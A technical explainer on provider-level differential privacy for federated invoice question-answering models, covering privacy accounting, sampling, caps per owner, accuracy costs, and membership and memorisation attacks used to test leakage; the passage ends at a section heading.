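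$$\xi(\alpha)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{k=0}^{\alpha}\binom{\alpha}{k}(1-q)^{\alpha-k}q^{k}\,e^{(k^2-k)/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

These losses simply add up over rounds, and at the end the program converts the total back:

$$\varepsilon=\min_{\alpha}\left[\,T\,\xi(\alpha)+\log\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}-\frac{\log\delta+\log\alpha}{\alpha-1}\right].$$

The strictest invoice model had σ = 2.85, $q$ = 0.2, $T$ = 10 and δ = 0.00001. For three orders, the formula gives:

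| Order α | Loss per round | Loss over 10 rounds | Added by the conversion | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.041 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| 14 | 0.051 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 0.062 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 1.14 |

The program tries many orders and keeps the best. Tito and colleagues report ε = 1 for this model rather than 1.11 because they used a newer accountant that computes the distribution of the privacy loss numerically. The noise is the same in both cases, but the newer accountant gives a tighter bound on ε.

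Sampling users greatly reduces the total privacy loss over many rounds. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) considers 2,500 rounds with a noise multiplier of 5.1, where each user joins a round with probability 0.02. The total is ε = 0.8 at δ = 10⁻⁸, but ε would be above 100 without the benefit of sampling.

The sampling rate is the number of units in a round divided by the number in the data, so with a large population, many rounds of training add little to ε. McMahan and colleagues calculated ε for a noise multiplier of 1 and about 1,000 users a round. With a million users, ε rises from 1.17 after one round to 8.13 after a million rounds. With a billion users, it rises only from 0.84 to 0.88. The invoice federation has 4,149 providers, so its privacy budget allows only a handful of rounds.

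### Why δ goes by the number of owners

A deliberately bad procedure shows the danger of a large δ. Suppose a company, for each of its providers, publishes all the provider's invoices with probability δ. This satisfies user-level differential privacy with ε = 0. With $N$ providers, it exposes $N\delta$ of them on average, so a δ of $1/N$ allows an average of one provider to be exposed per run. At δ = 0.00001 and 4,149 providers, the average is 0.04.

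Under a user-level guarantee, the protected units are owners, so δ should depend on the number of owners, regardless of how many documents they hold. If 500 people contribute a million documents, δ should be well below 1/500. A δ of 1/1,000,000 is strict enough, but only because it is far below 1/500.

The common choice of $\delta = 1/N^{1.1}$ is too weak when there are very few units. For ten clients it gives 0.08, which would allow an 8% chance of publishing all of a client's data. The rule is an upper limit, and a cautious engineer sets δ well below it. McMahan and colleagues used 10⁻⁹ for 763,430 users, although the rule would have allowed 3 × 10⁻⁷.

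A smaller δ is fairly cheap. In the strictest invoice model, the contest's formula gives an ε of 0.93 at δ = 0.0001, 1.11 at 0.00001 and about 1.28 at 0.000001. (This also clears up a small puzzle. The list of training settings in the invoice paper prints δ as "10e-5", literally 0.0001, while the text says 10⁻⁵. The noise multipliers fit the text.)

### The two invoice settings

Tito and colleagues trained for ten rounds. Each company took part in a round with probability 0.2 and used all its providers, so the sampling rate was 0.2. To reach ε = 8, 4 and 1, they needed noise multipliers of about 0.77, 1.14 and 2.85. They also trained as if one party held all the invoices, drawing about 1,000 of the 4,149 providers for each of ten steps. This raised the sampling rate to 0.24 and the noise multipliers to 0.83, 1.25 and 3.32.

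The contest's baseline, the example solution that the organisers gave to contestants, ran for five rounds with two companies on average, and each company drew 50 of its providers. A provider takes part only if the server draws its company and the company then draws the provider. Tobaben and colleagues multiply the two probabilities and use the smallest company, with 400 providers, to be safe:

$$q = 0.2\times\frac{50}{400} = 0.025.$$

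In the largest company, with 429 providers, the rate would be 0.023, so providers there get slightly more protection than the stated budget implies. With five rounds at this rate, the contest's formula gives ε = 1 for a noise multiplier of about 1.15.

The baseline has a much lower noise multiplier than the invoice paper's 2.85, but it leaves more noise in the average update, which is what affects the model. The baseline spreads its noise over 100 providers, which leaves 0.0115$C$ on every number in the average. The invoice paper's setting spreads more noise over about 830 providers, which leaves 0.0034$C$. Sampling fewer units allows a lower multiplier, but it also spreads the noise over fewer units.

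### What a larger unit costs

The same arithmetic shows why protecting providers costs more than protecting documents. Two average companies hold about 4,980 documents from about 830 providers. With the same noise multiplier of 2.85 and the same clipping bound, the figures are:

| Unit | Units in two average companies | Noise on each number in the average | Length of the whole noise vector |
|---|---|---|---|
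| Document | 4,980 | 0.0006$C$ | 9$C$ |
| Provider | 830 | 0.0034$C$ | 54$C$ |
| Client | 2 | 1.4$C$ | 22,500$C$ |

The noise is six times larger for providers than for documents because the average provider has six invoices. The last column multiplies the noise by the square root of the number of trained values, about 250 million here, to give the length of the noise vector. The average of the clipped updates can't be longer than $C$, so even with documents as the unit the noise is far longer than the signal. Training can still work because the noise is random and partly cancels over the rounds, while the useful changes accumulate. The length of the noise is also why so many people in this field train only a small part of a model. Cutting the trained values from 250 million to 3 million would shorten the noise vector about ninefold without changing ε.

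The real gap is probably smaller than six, because a provider's update draws on more than one invoice, but larger than the theoretical 2.4 for owners who are alike.

### Does drawing companies at random hide a provider?

The invoice budgets rely on the random selection of companies to reduce ε, but that step in the analysis is weaker than it looks. The theorem behind the accountant covers a procedure that draws each unit independently, as defined in the appendix to the contest report. Providers in the same company aren't drawn independently, because if one is drawn, its company took part, and the other 400 or so were also drawn or at least available to be drawn.

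Sampling helps privacy only as long as nobody can tell who was in the sample. The working paper *Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling* (Bun, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) shows how sampling whole groups can remove this benefit. Suppose a statistician tosses a coin to pick one of two groups, then publishes its member count with enough noise for ε = 1. The first group has either no members or one, and an attacker wants to know which. The second has $b$ members. If the published counts for the two groups looked alike, the coin toss would reduce ε from 1 to 0.62. But with $b$ = 5, ε is 0.99, because the attacker can tell from the published count which group was picked.

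In *Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes* (2020), Bun and colleagues prove a theorem about this for drawing some groups out of many. Suppose the analysis has ε = 1 without sampling and the draw picks a fifth of the groups. Independent sampling at that rate would lower ε to 0.30. With groups of five members, the theorem puts the worst-case ε at 0.9999 or higher, and the invoice companies are much larger groups, with at least 400 providers each. The theorem covers only procedures with δ = 0, so Gaussian noise needs a separate calculation.

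Take one round with σ = 2.85 and a provider at company A, which takes part with probability 0.2. Measure everything in units of $C$. If A sits out, the noisy sum centres on 0. If A takes part without the provider, it centres on $L$, the shift due to A's other providers, and with the provider it centres on $L+1$. The observer therefore compares two mixtures:

$$0.8\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)+0.2\,\mathcal N(L,\sigma^2)\quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)+0.2\,\mathcal N(L+1,\sigma^2).$$

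Suppose the observed sum is two standard deviations above $L$, which mildly suggests that the provider was there. The strength of that evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

| Shift $L$ due to A's other providers | Evidence that the provider was present |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| Any, if A takes part for certain | 0.64 |

Choosing companies at random doesn't protect provider A, because A's presence leaves a trace. If most updates reach the clipping bound, 400 of them in unrelated directions add up to a length of about 20 times the bound, which is seven times the noise in that direction. Updates that point the same way add up to far more. An observer who knows the other data, as the definition of differential privacy assumes, can therefore tell whether A took part. The server already has this information because it picked the companies.

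Using only some of the companies each round still gives some benefit, because a provider loses privacy only in rounds when its company takes part, about two in ten. The budget can be recalculated on the assumption that everyone knows which companies took part, which is safe because extra knowledge can only make the attacker stronger. For the invoice paper, the third column uses the exact Gaussian formula, averaged over how many rounds a company might join. For the contest baseline, it uses the Rényi formula and still accounts for the draw of 50 providers inside each company, since nothing reveals that draw.

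| Setting | Stated ε | ε if participation is known | ε if the company joins every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice paper, σ = 2.85 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Invoice paper, σ = 1.14 | 4 | 8.6 | 15 |
| Invoice paper, σ = 0.77 | 8 | 14.5 | 25 |
| Contest baseline, σ ≈ 1.15 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The models are still private at the provider level, but the budget the analysis supports is about two to three times the stated one. Restoring ε = 1 in the first row would take a noise multiplier of about 7 instead of 2.85. The centralised comparison models don't have this problem because their training samples providers directly.

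The same gap appears in the example with 2,500 rounds. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* gives ε = 0.8 when the sampling is secret, and about 8.3 when the calculation relies only on each user taking part in 2% of the rounds. Phones can plausibly keep the sampling secret because each is one of a great many, but ten companies can't.

*Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022) argues that client sampling and sampling inside the client need a joint analysis. *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy* (2024) offers a lemma for sampling clients first and then individual records. A gain from both stages is compatible with the figures above, which fall when companies sometimes sit out, though not as far as multiplying the two sampling rates would suggest.

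### Caps on documents per owner

A cap limits how many documents one owner may contribute. What it achieves depends on which method it goes with.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to get a user-level guarantee for language models. The first keeps at most $k$ records per user, selected by any method, trains with ordinary document-level privacy and applies group privacy for $k$ records. The second, user-wise DP-SGD, samples users instead of records at each step and clips each user's combined gradient.

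On the first route, the cap is part of the proof because without it the largest owner's document count determines the guarantee for everyone. In the invoice data, that owner is a provider with 2,283 documents. With Gaussian noise, keeping the owner's budget fixed means increasing the noise in proportion to the cap $k$, while the number of usable documents grows more slowly because many owners have fewer than $k$. With a cap of one, the invoice training has one unit of noise for 4,149 documents. With a cap of six, it has six units for at most 24,900 documents, so the noise per document would be no lower even if every provider had exactly six. With no cap, it would have 2,283 units for 24,900 documents, or about 380 times as much noise per document as with a cap of one.

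By this measure the best cap is always one. A larger cap can still help when one document per owner is a poor sample of what the model has to learn. For example, an owner's second invoice may contain questions that the first did not. That benefit is hard to predict, so choosing $k$ requires experiments.

When the method clips each owner's combined update, the privacy proof doesn't need a cap on the owner's data, so a cap affects only the owner's influence on the model and the computing time. DP-FedAvg has such a cap, $\hat w$, and gives a user with $n_k$ examples the weight $\min(n_k/\hat w,\,1)$. Users with more data count for more until they reach $\hat w$ examples, after which the weight stays at 1. McMahan and colleagues avoided unequal weights in their experiments by giving every user exactly 1,600 tokens (words or punctuation marks) of text.

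FL-PROVIDER-DP gives each provider's clipped update equal weight. A provider with one invoice can change the model as much as the provider with 2,283, which supplies only one of its company's 429 updates. That update must represent all 2,283 invoices in a single vector of length at most $C$. Limiting each provider's influence is the purpose of user-level privacy, but it also accounts for much of the lost accuracy when a few suppliers dominate the dataset. Capping each provider at 100 documents would drop at least 2,614 invoices, more than a tenth of the collection, without changing the privacy budget.

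## What training experiments show about the cost in accuracy

Noise calculations show that protecting a provider takes more noise than protecting an invoice, but we need training runs to measure how well the finished model will read invoices.

Both invoice projects score their models with ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity), which compares the model's answer with the correct one letter by letter. An answer with one wrong letter in ten scores 90 out of 100, so a small character-recognition error doesn't count as a complete failure.

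### Invoices with the provider as the unit

Tito and colleagues started from a model already trained to answer questions about other kinds of documents. It scored 44.6 on the invoices before any further training. They then trained it on the invoices, and every private version protected whole providers, with δ = 0.00001. Tobaben and colleagues ran a contest whose entrants had to start from the same model and also protect whole providers.

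| Training | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tito and colleagues, all invoices in one place | 90.9 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Tito and colleagues, federated | 88.7 | 65.8 | 61.9 | 57.5 |
| Contest baseline, federated | – | 51.3 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| Contest runner-up, federated | – | 60.3 | 60.2 | 57.2 |
| Contest winner, federated | – | 62.3 | 61.2 | 58.5 |

The contest's non-private baseline scored 88.73, exactly the same as the federated model in the invoice paper, so the test questions are almost certainly the same and the rows are comparable. The best non-private contest entry scored 88.9.

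Federated training without differential privacy adds 44 points to the untuned model's score. With differential privacy it adds 21 points at ε = 8, 17 at ε = 4 and 13 at ε = 1, so even the loosest of these privacy budgets removes about half of the gain. The contest baseline adds fewer than 7 points at ε = 8.

The federated model loses 23 points between no privacy and ε = 8, but only 8 more between ε = 8 and ε = 1. Much of the loss probably comes from parts of the method that hardly depend on ε, such as clipping, giving every provider equal weight, and stopping after ten rounds. A run with clipping but no noise would separate these effects, but Tito and colleagues didn't include one.

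Federation itself seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, by 2 points without privacy and by 1 to 5 points with it. The private comparison favors the federated models, though, because their stated ε of 8 is about 14.5 if participation is known. The first row is therefore a better measure of how much accuracy is lost to provider-level privacy.

In the earlier invoice paper, Tito and colleagues scored higher than the contest winner at ε = 8 and slightly higher at ε = 4, but the winner scored higher at ε = 1. One likely reason for their higher scores is that they spread the noise over about 830 providers a round, compared with about 100 in the contest baseline.

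The contest's other track rewarded low communication and had no privacy requirement. Its winning team trained a separate model on each of four companies' invoices. Each model scored about 76 on the validation questions after one pass over the data and about 83 after sixteen. A company that wants an invoice reader for its own use would therefore do much better by training alone than by joining the federation at ε = 8. The model would memorise some of the company's providers, but it would never leave the company. Private federation makes more sense for companies that have far fewer invoices than these or that intend to give the model to others.

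### Why fewer trained values and more rounds helped

The winner of the privacy track made two main changes to the baseline. It trained only a small part of the model, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and it ran 30 rounds instead of 5.

LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. A typical weight matrix in the invoice model has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. LoRA writes the correction as the product of two thin matrices. At a thickness (rank) of 6, each has 768 × 6 numbers, so the correction takes 9,216 numbers. The team that won the communication track used LoRA and trained 3.4 million values instead of 250 million. Of the 3.4 million, 2.75 million were outside the thin matrices.

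Training 3.4 million values instead of 250 million makes the noise vector about 8.6 times shorter, while a provider's clipped update can be as long as before. The clipping bound sets the sensitivity, which is the limit on what one provider can change, whatever the size of the model. Tobaben and colleagues describe the benefit of training fewer values as lower sensitivity, but that is right only if the engineer also lowers the clipping bound.

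In the communication track, which had no noise, LoRA scored 85.7 against 88.7 for full training, and it needed seven rounds to reach a score that full training reached in four. But with noise in the updates, the smaller model is the better choice.

The extra rounds used little additional bandwidth, since each message was much smaller, and needed surprisingly little extra noise to keep the same privacy guarantee. If the winner kept the baseline's sampling rate of 0.025, the contest's formula requires a noise multiplier of about 1.15 for five rounds at ε = 1 and about 1.25 for thirty. Useful changes add up roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, while random noise grows with its square root. Six times as many rounds therefore improve the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of up to $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$, before accounting for the roughly 8% of extra noise. If everyone knows which companies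 took part, the extra rounds also raise the real privacy budget from about 2.0 to about 2.4, but they are still worthwhile.

The runner-up found that its optimiser, AdamW, was also reducing accuracy. AdamW rescales each gradient before updating the model, which often made updates longer, so clipping removed more of each one. After the deadline the team replaced AdamW with plain momentum, and its score at ε = 1 rose from 57.2 to 59.2, above the winner's. This supports the suspicion that clipping accounts for a good part of the gap.

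### The missing document-level run

Neither invoice paper trained a model with document-level privacy. The drop from 88.7 with no privacy to 65.8 with provider-level privacy therefore can't show how much accuracy a company would recover by protecting single invoices instead.

The published scores allow a crude guess at how much a document-level model would gain. In the centralised runs, the noise multiplier at ε = 1 was four times the multiplier at ε = 8, and the score was 5.7 points lower. In the federated runs, the multiplier was 3.7 times as high and the score was 8.3 points lower. Protecting documents instead of providers at the same ε would make the noise about six times smaller. If scores kept changing at the same rate, a document-level model at ε = 8 would gain roughly 7 to 11 points, which is half the gap or less. But document-level training clips at every step and would need different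 settings, so the true figure could be well outside that range.

### Translation with sentences or whole documents as the unit

A direct comparison requires training on the same data with two different units of privacy. Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2024), in *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text*, did this for machine translation, with units one level smaller than those in the invoice problem. They protected either single sentences or the whole documents containing them, which were conversations or speech sessions. They used mLongT5, a model built for long texts.

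| Collection | Training sentences | Training documents |
|---|---|---|
| BSD, invented business conversations, Japanese to English | 20,000 | 670 |
| MAIA, real customer-support chats, German and English | 13,380 | 355 |
| Europarl, European Parliament proceedings, German and English | 1,454,229 | 143,706 |

The experiments compared sentence-level and document-level translation models at the same ε, so the document-level models needed more noise. Scores are in BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On the customer-support chats at ε = 10, the sentence-level model scored about 35, while every document-level model scored low. On the business conversations, the document-level model scored around 10 points below the sentence-level model for ε above 10, even after extra training on public text. On the parliamentary data, the document-level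 model without public pre-training learned nothing useful under any private budget.

The parliamentary result is the clearest comparison, because the two kinds of model scored almost the same on that data without noise. On the support chats, the document-level models were worse even without privacy, so part of that gap is not due to the privacy unit. The design also changes input length along with the privacy unit. To protect a document, Vu and colleagues joined its sentences into one long input, which is harder to learn from. They could have kept the sentences separate and clipped their combined gradient, as the invoice method does with a provider's invoices. That might have reduced accuracy less.

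Public data recovered much of the lost accuracy. Vu and colleagues first trained the document-level model without privacy on WMT22, a large public translation collection, and this version beat the document-level model without public pretraining at every privacy budget. Private training on the target documents then improved it only slightly, so most of its accuracy came from the public data.

They also measured what a unit that is too small lets through. The test has three steps:

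1. An attacker guesses that a sentence was in the training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold.
2. Software picks out personal details, such as names, in the sentences that the attacker correctly identified.
3. The score is the share of all personal details in the tested training sentences that this recovers.

On the support chats, the sentence-level model leaked about 80% of the details without differential privacy and about 40% at ε = 10. The document-level models leaked less than 25% without differential privacy and none with it. At ε = 10, the attack on the sentence-level model still identified lines containing a person's name and a website address. Such details recur throughout a conversation. The longest chat has 99 sentences, so an ε of 10 for each sentence allows an ε of up to 990 for the whole chat, with a δ too large for the guarantee to be meaningful.

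These figures are weaker evidence than they look. An attacker who flagged half the sentences at random would also recover half the details, and Vu and colleagues treat 50% as the level a private model should stay below. The attack flags a sentence when the model's error on it is below the average error of the non-private sentence-level model. A document-level model that translates badly makes larger errors on everything, so the attack flags almost nothing, and the measured leak is zero partly because the model learned so little.

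### Two routes to user-level privacy in language models

Two 2024 studies compare methods for language models to find the best way to obtain a user-level guarantee. One method clips each record's gradient and then converts the record-level guarantee to a user-level one, and the other clips each user's combined gradient.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* used LoRA to train GPT-2 small, a model with 125 million parameters, on two datasets. The first was 240,173 emails from the company Enron, with the sender as the privacy unit. The second was BookSum, a set of 9,600 passages, with the book as the unit (about 184 books). The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

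| Data and unit | Method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy, ten records per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, sender | Clip records, then convert | 33.50 | 31.01 | 28.51 | 19.53 |
| Enron, sender | Clip each sender's combined gradient | 33.36 | 30.98 | 28.32 | 18.64 |
| BookSum, book | Clip records, then convert | 27.41 | 27.17 | 27.00 | 25.62 |
| BookSum, book | Clip each book's combined gradient | 27.29 | 27.15 | 27.02 | 24.12 |

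Clipping per user was more accurate in almost every case, but by 0.2 points or less, while privacy lowered accuracy on the emails by 9 points or more with either method. Converting a record-level guarantee into a user-level one requires only a few changes to an existing private training program. The comparison put conversion at a disadvantage, because senders with fewer records than the cap had some of them repeated to fill it, and the median sender had only two records.

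The experiments also varied the cap on records per owner. Ponomareva and colleagues expect that a cap above one will often help, and the results on the emails are consistent with this. With record-level clipping at ε = 1, a cap of five gave a perplexity of 34.26, compared with 35.67 for a cap of two and 35.23 for a cap of ten. At ε = 8, where the noise is weaker, a cap of ten was best.

The study also tested whether the theoretical gains for similar owners appear in practice. It measured the distance between users' averaged gradients, because an algorithm by Asi and Liu (2024) can add less noise when they cluster tightly. The algorithm would need that distance to be no more than about a tenth of the clipping bound, but in these datasets it was about equal to the bound. Invoice providers would therefore probably not gain much from such methods.

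Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale, with a model of 350 million parameters. One dataset was 136 million posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. The other was about 708,000 news articles, with each of 8,759 websites counted as a user. They fixed the number of gradients computed per step so that no method could get better results simply by using more computation.

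With per-user clipping, a fixed compute budget can go toward more users per step or more examples from each user. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, it was better to increase the number of users to 512 per step, with one example each, before adding examples per user. Earlier federated experiments on this data had used 1,000 users with 256 examples each. Using 4,096 users with 64 examples each took about the same amount of computation and gave a lower error.

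Doubling the users in a step nearly halves the noise on the average gradient across users. Doubling the examples per user helps only by making each user's average gradient shorter, which allows a lower clipping bound, and only to the extent that the user's examples differ from one another. By this reasoning, the contest baseline, with about 100 providers per round, was limited by the number of providers rather than the number of invoices.

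For record-level clipping, the best cap on examples per user was close to the median number per user, about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on the news data. With both methods tuned, per-user clipping was at least as good in every Stack Overflow setting and in many of the news settings. Its advantage was largest at small ε and large computing budgets. Training with user-level privacy beat the untuned model every time.

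The absolute gains were modest on the news data, where all results at ε = 4 lie within roughly 0.1 of each other on an error scale of about 3. The privacy budgets for the news data were also calculated for ten times as many websites as there were. In both datasets, the program shuffled the data instead of sampling it independently, which Charles and colleagues say is fine for comparing methods but not for stating a real guarantee. The study is therefore a good guide to which method to use but a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost at a given ε.

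### Results from 2026

More recent experiments look better for private training, but partly because of the unit they protect. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) protects single training problems in a kind of reinforcement learning where the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers. The training combines all the attempts at a problem and clips once. If it clipped each attempt separately, one problem could shift the sum once for every attempt, as a provider can with every invoice.

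Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained with LoRA at ε = 8. It kept 85% of the non-private gain on the mathematics problems in MATH and 90% on those in GSM8K, but only 45% on the everyday reasoning questions in CommonsenseQA. The invoice model kept 48% at the same ε with the provider as its unit, but so much else differs between the experiments that the unit can't fully explain the difference. The mathematics gains were also small to begin with, and private training beat a control without the reward signal by 2.65 points on MATH. A person who wrote many of the problems would get a weaker guarantee than the stated one.

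Under user-level privacy, the choice of public data can greatly affect a model's performance. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, used part of the Enron data to learn privately which mixture of public text suited it best. They trained a model on that mixture, then fine-tuned it privately on the remaining emails. Because no user's emails were in both parts, the first step left less data for fine-tuning but used no extra privacy budget. Perplexity fell by up to 16% compared with standard mixtures, a far larger effect than that of choosing between the two user-level methods in the earlier Enron study.

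But perplexity may not reflect all of the lost accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The unit of privacy was a sequence of 512 tokens (word pieces), so a long article spans several units. They had the model write articles and measured the percentage of its claims that the real article supported.

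| Topics | Before fine-tuning | No privacy | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent AI products and models | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Science | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

Private training at ε = 8 did not make the model more accurate on the AI topics, most of which were new to it, although its training error fell steadily. At ε = 16, the private model often had lower perplexity on the science topics than the non-private one but still made more false claims. Both user-level studies from 2024 measure perplexity or the closely related prediction error on test text, so they could understate the loss in accuracy that users would notice.

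Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. The private models learned a fact only after it had appeared several times, and under stricter privacy budgets they didn't learn it even at the highest frequencies tested. A tax number on forty of a provider's invoices counts as forty repetitions under document-level clipping, so the model may still memorise it, but it counts only once under provider-level clipping. Provider-level clipping also stops the model from learning harmless regularities that belong to one provider, such as where that provider prints the total, however many of its invoices are in the training data.

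## Testing invoice models by asking whether a provider was in the training data

Tito and colleagues attacked their own private and non-private models with 850 invoices they had set aside for this purpose. The 307 providers with other invoices in the training data are "seen", and the 353 with none are "unseen".

### An attacker who holds other invoices

The attacker holds some of a provider's invoices, but none that were used in training. Researchers had usually tested membership attacks on the training records themselves, which gives the attacker an advantage.

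The attack on one provider goes like this:

1. The attacker takes the provider's invoices and prepares questions whose answers are printed on them.
2. They put each question to the model and record some signals from its response.
3. They combine the signals from all the questions into a short list of numbers that describes how the model behaves on this provider.
4. A decision rule turns the list into "seen" or "unseen".

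The signals fall into four groups:

- **Correctness:** whether the answer is exactly right, and how close its spelling is to the right answer (the score that ANLS averages).
- **Loss and confidence:** how improbable the model rates the correct answer, and how probable it rates its own.
- **Change through training:** how far the loss and the confidence moved between the public starting model and the model trained on invoices.
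- **Memory:** whether the model can still answer after the researchers remove the answer from the page.

The second signal in the memory group doesn't require a question. The researchers take the model's most likely output for a page, delete that text from the page, and run the model again. If the model produces much the same text, that text probably didn't come from the page.

### Removing the answer from the page

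The memory signals come from a separate experiment, the memorisation test. As in the WMTW example, Tito and colleagues blurred a detail such as the provider's name, deleted every exact or near match from the recognised text, and then asked the model for it. They left everything else unchanged, so the model could still recognise the provider by the page's layout.

The model trained centrally (with all invoices in one place) and without privacy protection gave the right name on 3.55% of 1,333 pages from seen providers (about 47 pages). On 1,178 pages from unseen providers, it was right 0.17% of the time, or twice. Tito and colleagues suspect that even these few correct answers came from clues their code had failed to remove from the page, such as the web address www.kcci.com for a television station called KCCI. Among answers with a model confidence of at least 0.9, the rates were 4.66% for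 seen providers and zero for unseen ones. Before any training on invoices, the model never gave the right name.

The 3.55% rate is low because it is an average over providers, most of which the model didn't memorise. But the model gave the right name on every test invoice from five providers, so those five have lost their secret completely.

E-mail addresses leaked more, with the same model recovering 13% of them on 133 pages from seen providers. The comparison group has only eight pages, because few invoices from unseen providers had a usable question about an e-mail address. The model got none of these addresses right, but its partial-credit score for spelling was higher on those pages (39.9 against 32.7), so that score is not a reliable sign of memorisation here.

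Another test needs no knowledge of the victim. Tito and colleagues took invoices from unseen providers that showed no tax number or registration number, and asked the non-private model for both. A model with no relevant information should give scattered answers. But the fifteen most frequent answers accounted for about 390 replies, and 280 of those were the same tax number, which belongs to Airborne Express, a provider in the training data. Another 42 or so answers look like misspelt or shortened versions of it. The most frequent answers also included numbers belonging to two law firms and a radio station from the training data, and 103 of the model's answers matched training answers to different questions, such as telephone numbers.

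So anyone with any invoice could collect real tax numbers from this model, though without learning whose they were. Questions about tax numbers were rare in training, which probably explains why the model repeated a few it had memorized. Tito and colleagues ran this test only on the non-private model.

With provider-level protection at ε = 8, recall of hidden names fell from 3.55% to 0.03% under central training, and the federated model scored 0.15%. One correct answer in 1,333 would be 0.08%, so 0.03% is presumably an average over several runs. Neither private model recovered any e-mail addresses.

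These private models had also learned much less about invoices in general and trained on each provider fewer times. The non-private central model made ten passes over the data, while the private one sampled each provider about 2.4 times on average. Some of the drop in memorisation would have happened without noise. A non-private model trained for as short a time would show how much, but the published memorisation results don't include one.

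### Attacking with and without prior knowledge

Tito and colleagues built two versions of the provider attack, for two kinds of attacker.

The no-knowledge attacker can only query the finished model and check its answers against the page. They don't know which providers were in the training data, so they have no examples to learn from. They record the share of right answers and the average spelling score for each provider, then use K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group providers with similar results. With two clusters, the attacker labels the one with the higher accuracy "seen".

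The partial-knowledge attacker already knows whether some providers were in the training data. Tito and colleagues revealed this for a random 15% of the providers, half seen in training and half unseen, which is about 100 when all 660 are used. The attacker can also read the model's loss and confidence, and can query the public starting model for comparison. The attacker trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, on six signals for the known providers, then applies it to the rest.

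A company inside the federation meets most of the conditions assumed for the second attacker. It knows that its own 400 or so providers were in the training data, far more than the 50 known members in the experiment, and it has the model, so it can compute the loss and the confidence.

Extra signals help only an attacker who has labelled examples. On providers with at least five questions, the random forest scored 58.2% using correctness alone, 59.8% with loss and confidence added, and 61.7% with all six signals. K-means, which has no labels to show which signals matter, scored 60.3% using correctness alone but 49.2%, no better than chance, with all six.

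The memory signals worked best as a separate vote. When Tito and colleagues fed them into K-means, accuracy on providers with at least ten questions fell from 65.1% to 58.2%. When they built a small classifier from each of the three memory signals and took a majority vote, accuracy rose to 66.3%. The same vote with the random forest reached 67.0%, the best result against any model. The name test gives no signal for most providers, so it adds noise when used as one ordinary signal among several, but its positive results are nearly always correct.

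### What the attacks achieved

The table gives the percentage of providers that each attack classified correctly. The private models all protect whole providers.

| Model | No knowledge, all providers | Partial knowledge, all providers | No knowledge, ten or more questions | Partial knowledge, ten or more questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central, no privacy | 56.1 | 59.7 | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| Central, ε = 8 | 55.1 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 58.6 |
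| Central, ε = 4 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 59.0 | 54.9 |
| Central, ε = 1 | 55.4 | 51.7 | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| Federated, no privacy | 54.0 | 55.6 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| Federated, ε = 8 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 61.5 | 56.4 |
| Federated, ε = 4 | 53.3 | 52.5 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Federated, ε = 1 | 56.3 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 54.7 |

An attacker who always guessed "unseen" without using the model would score 53.5% on the full set of providers, because more of them are unseen than seen. Neither attack does clearly better than that on the full set against the private models.

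The no-knowledge attack on the central non-private model improves with more questions per provider, from 56% on all providers to 60% on those with at least five questions and 65% on those with at least ten. The seen providers average only about 14 test questions each, from one or two invoices. A real customer who gets an invoice every month would have many more, so these figures probably understate what such a customer could do to an unprotected model.

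The evidence for provider-level privacy is in the last column. With central training, the partial-knowledge attack drops from 65.2% without privacy to 58.6% at ε = 8 and 53.0% at ε = 1. The federated pair is a cleaner comparison because both models trained for ten rounds with about two companies per round. In that pair, the attack falls from 62.1% without privacy to 56.4% at ε = 8.

The no-knowledge attack scores between 60.0% and 61.5% on federated models, whether they were trained with no differential privacy, an ε of 8 or an ε of 1. If the attack were detecting traces of individual providers, its score should fall as the noise gets stronger.

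Against private models, the better-informed attacker does worse. Its random forest learns from at most 100 examples, and when the six signals carry almost no information about membership, it fits chance patterns in those examples. An attacker with partial knowledge could use the simpler method instead, so the protection should be judged against the stronger of the two attacks. By that standard, privacy at ε = 8 lowers attack success against central training only from 65.2% to 60.8%.

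### Why 60% may not be a leak

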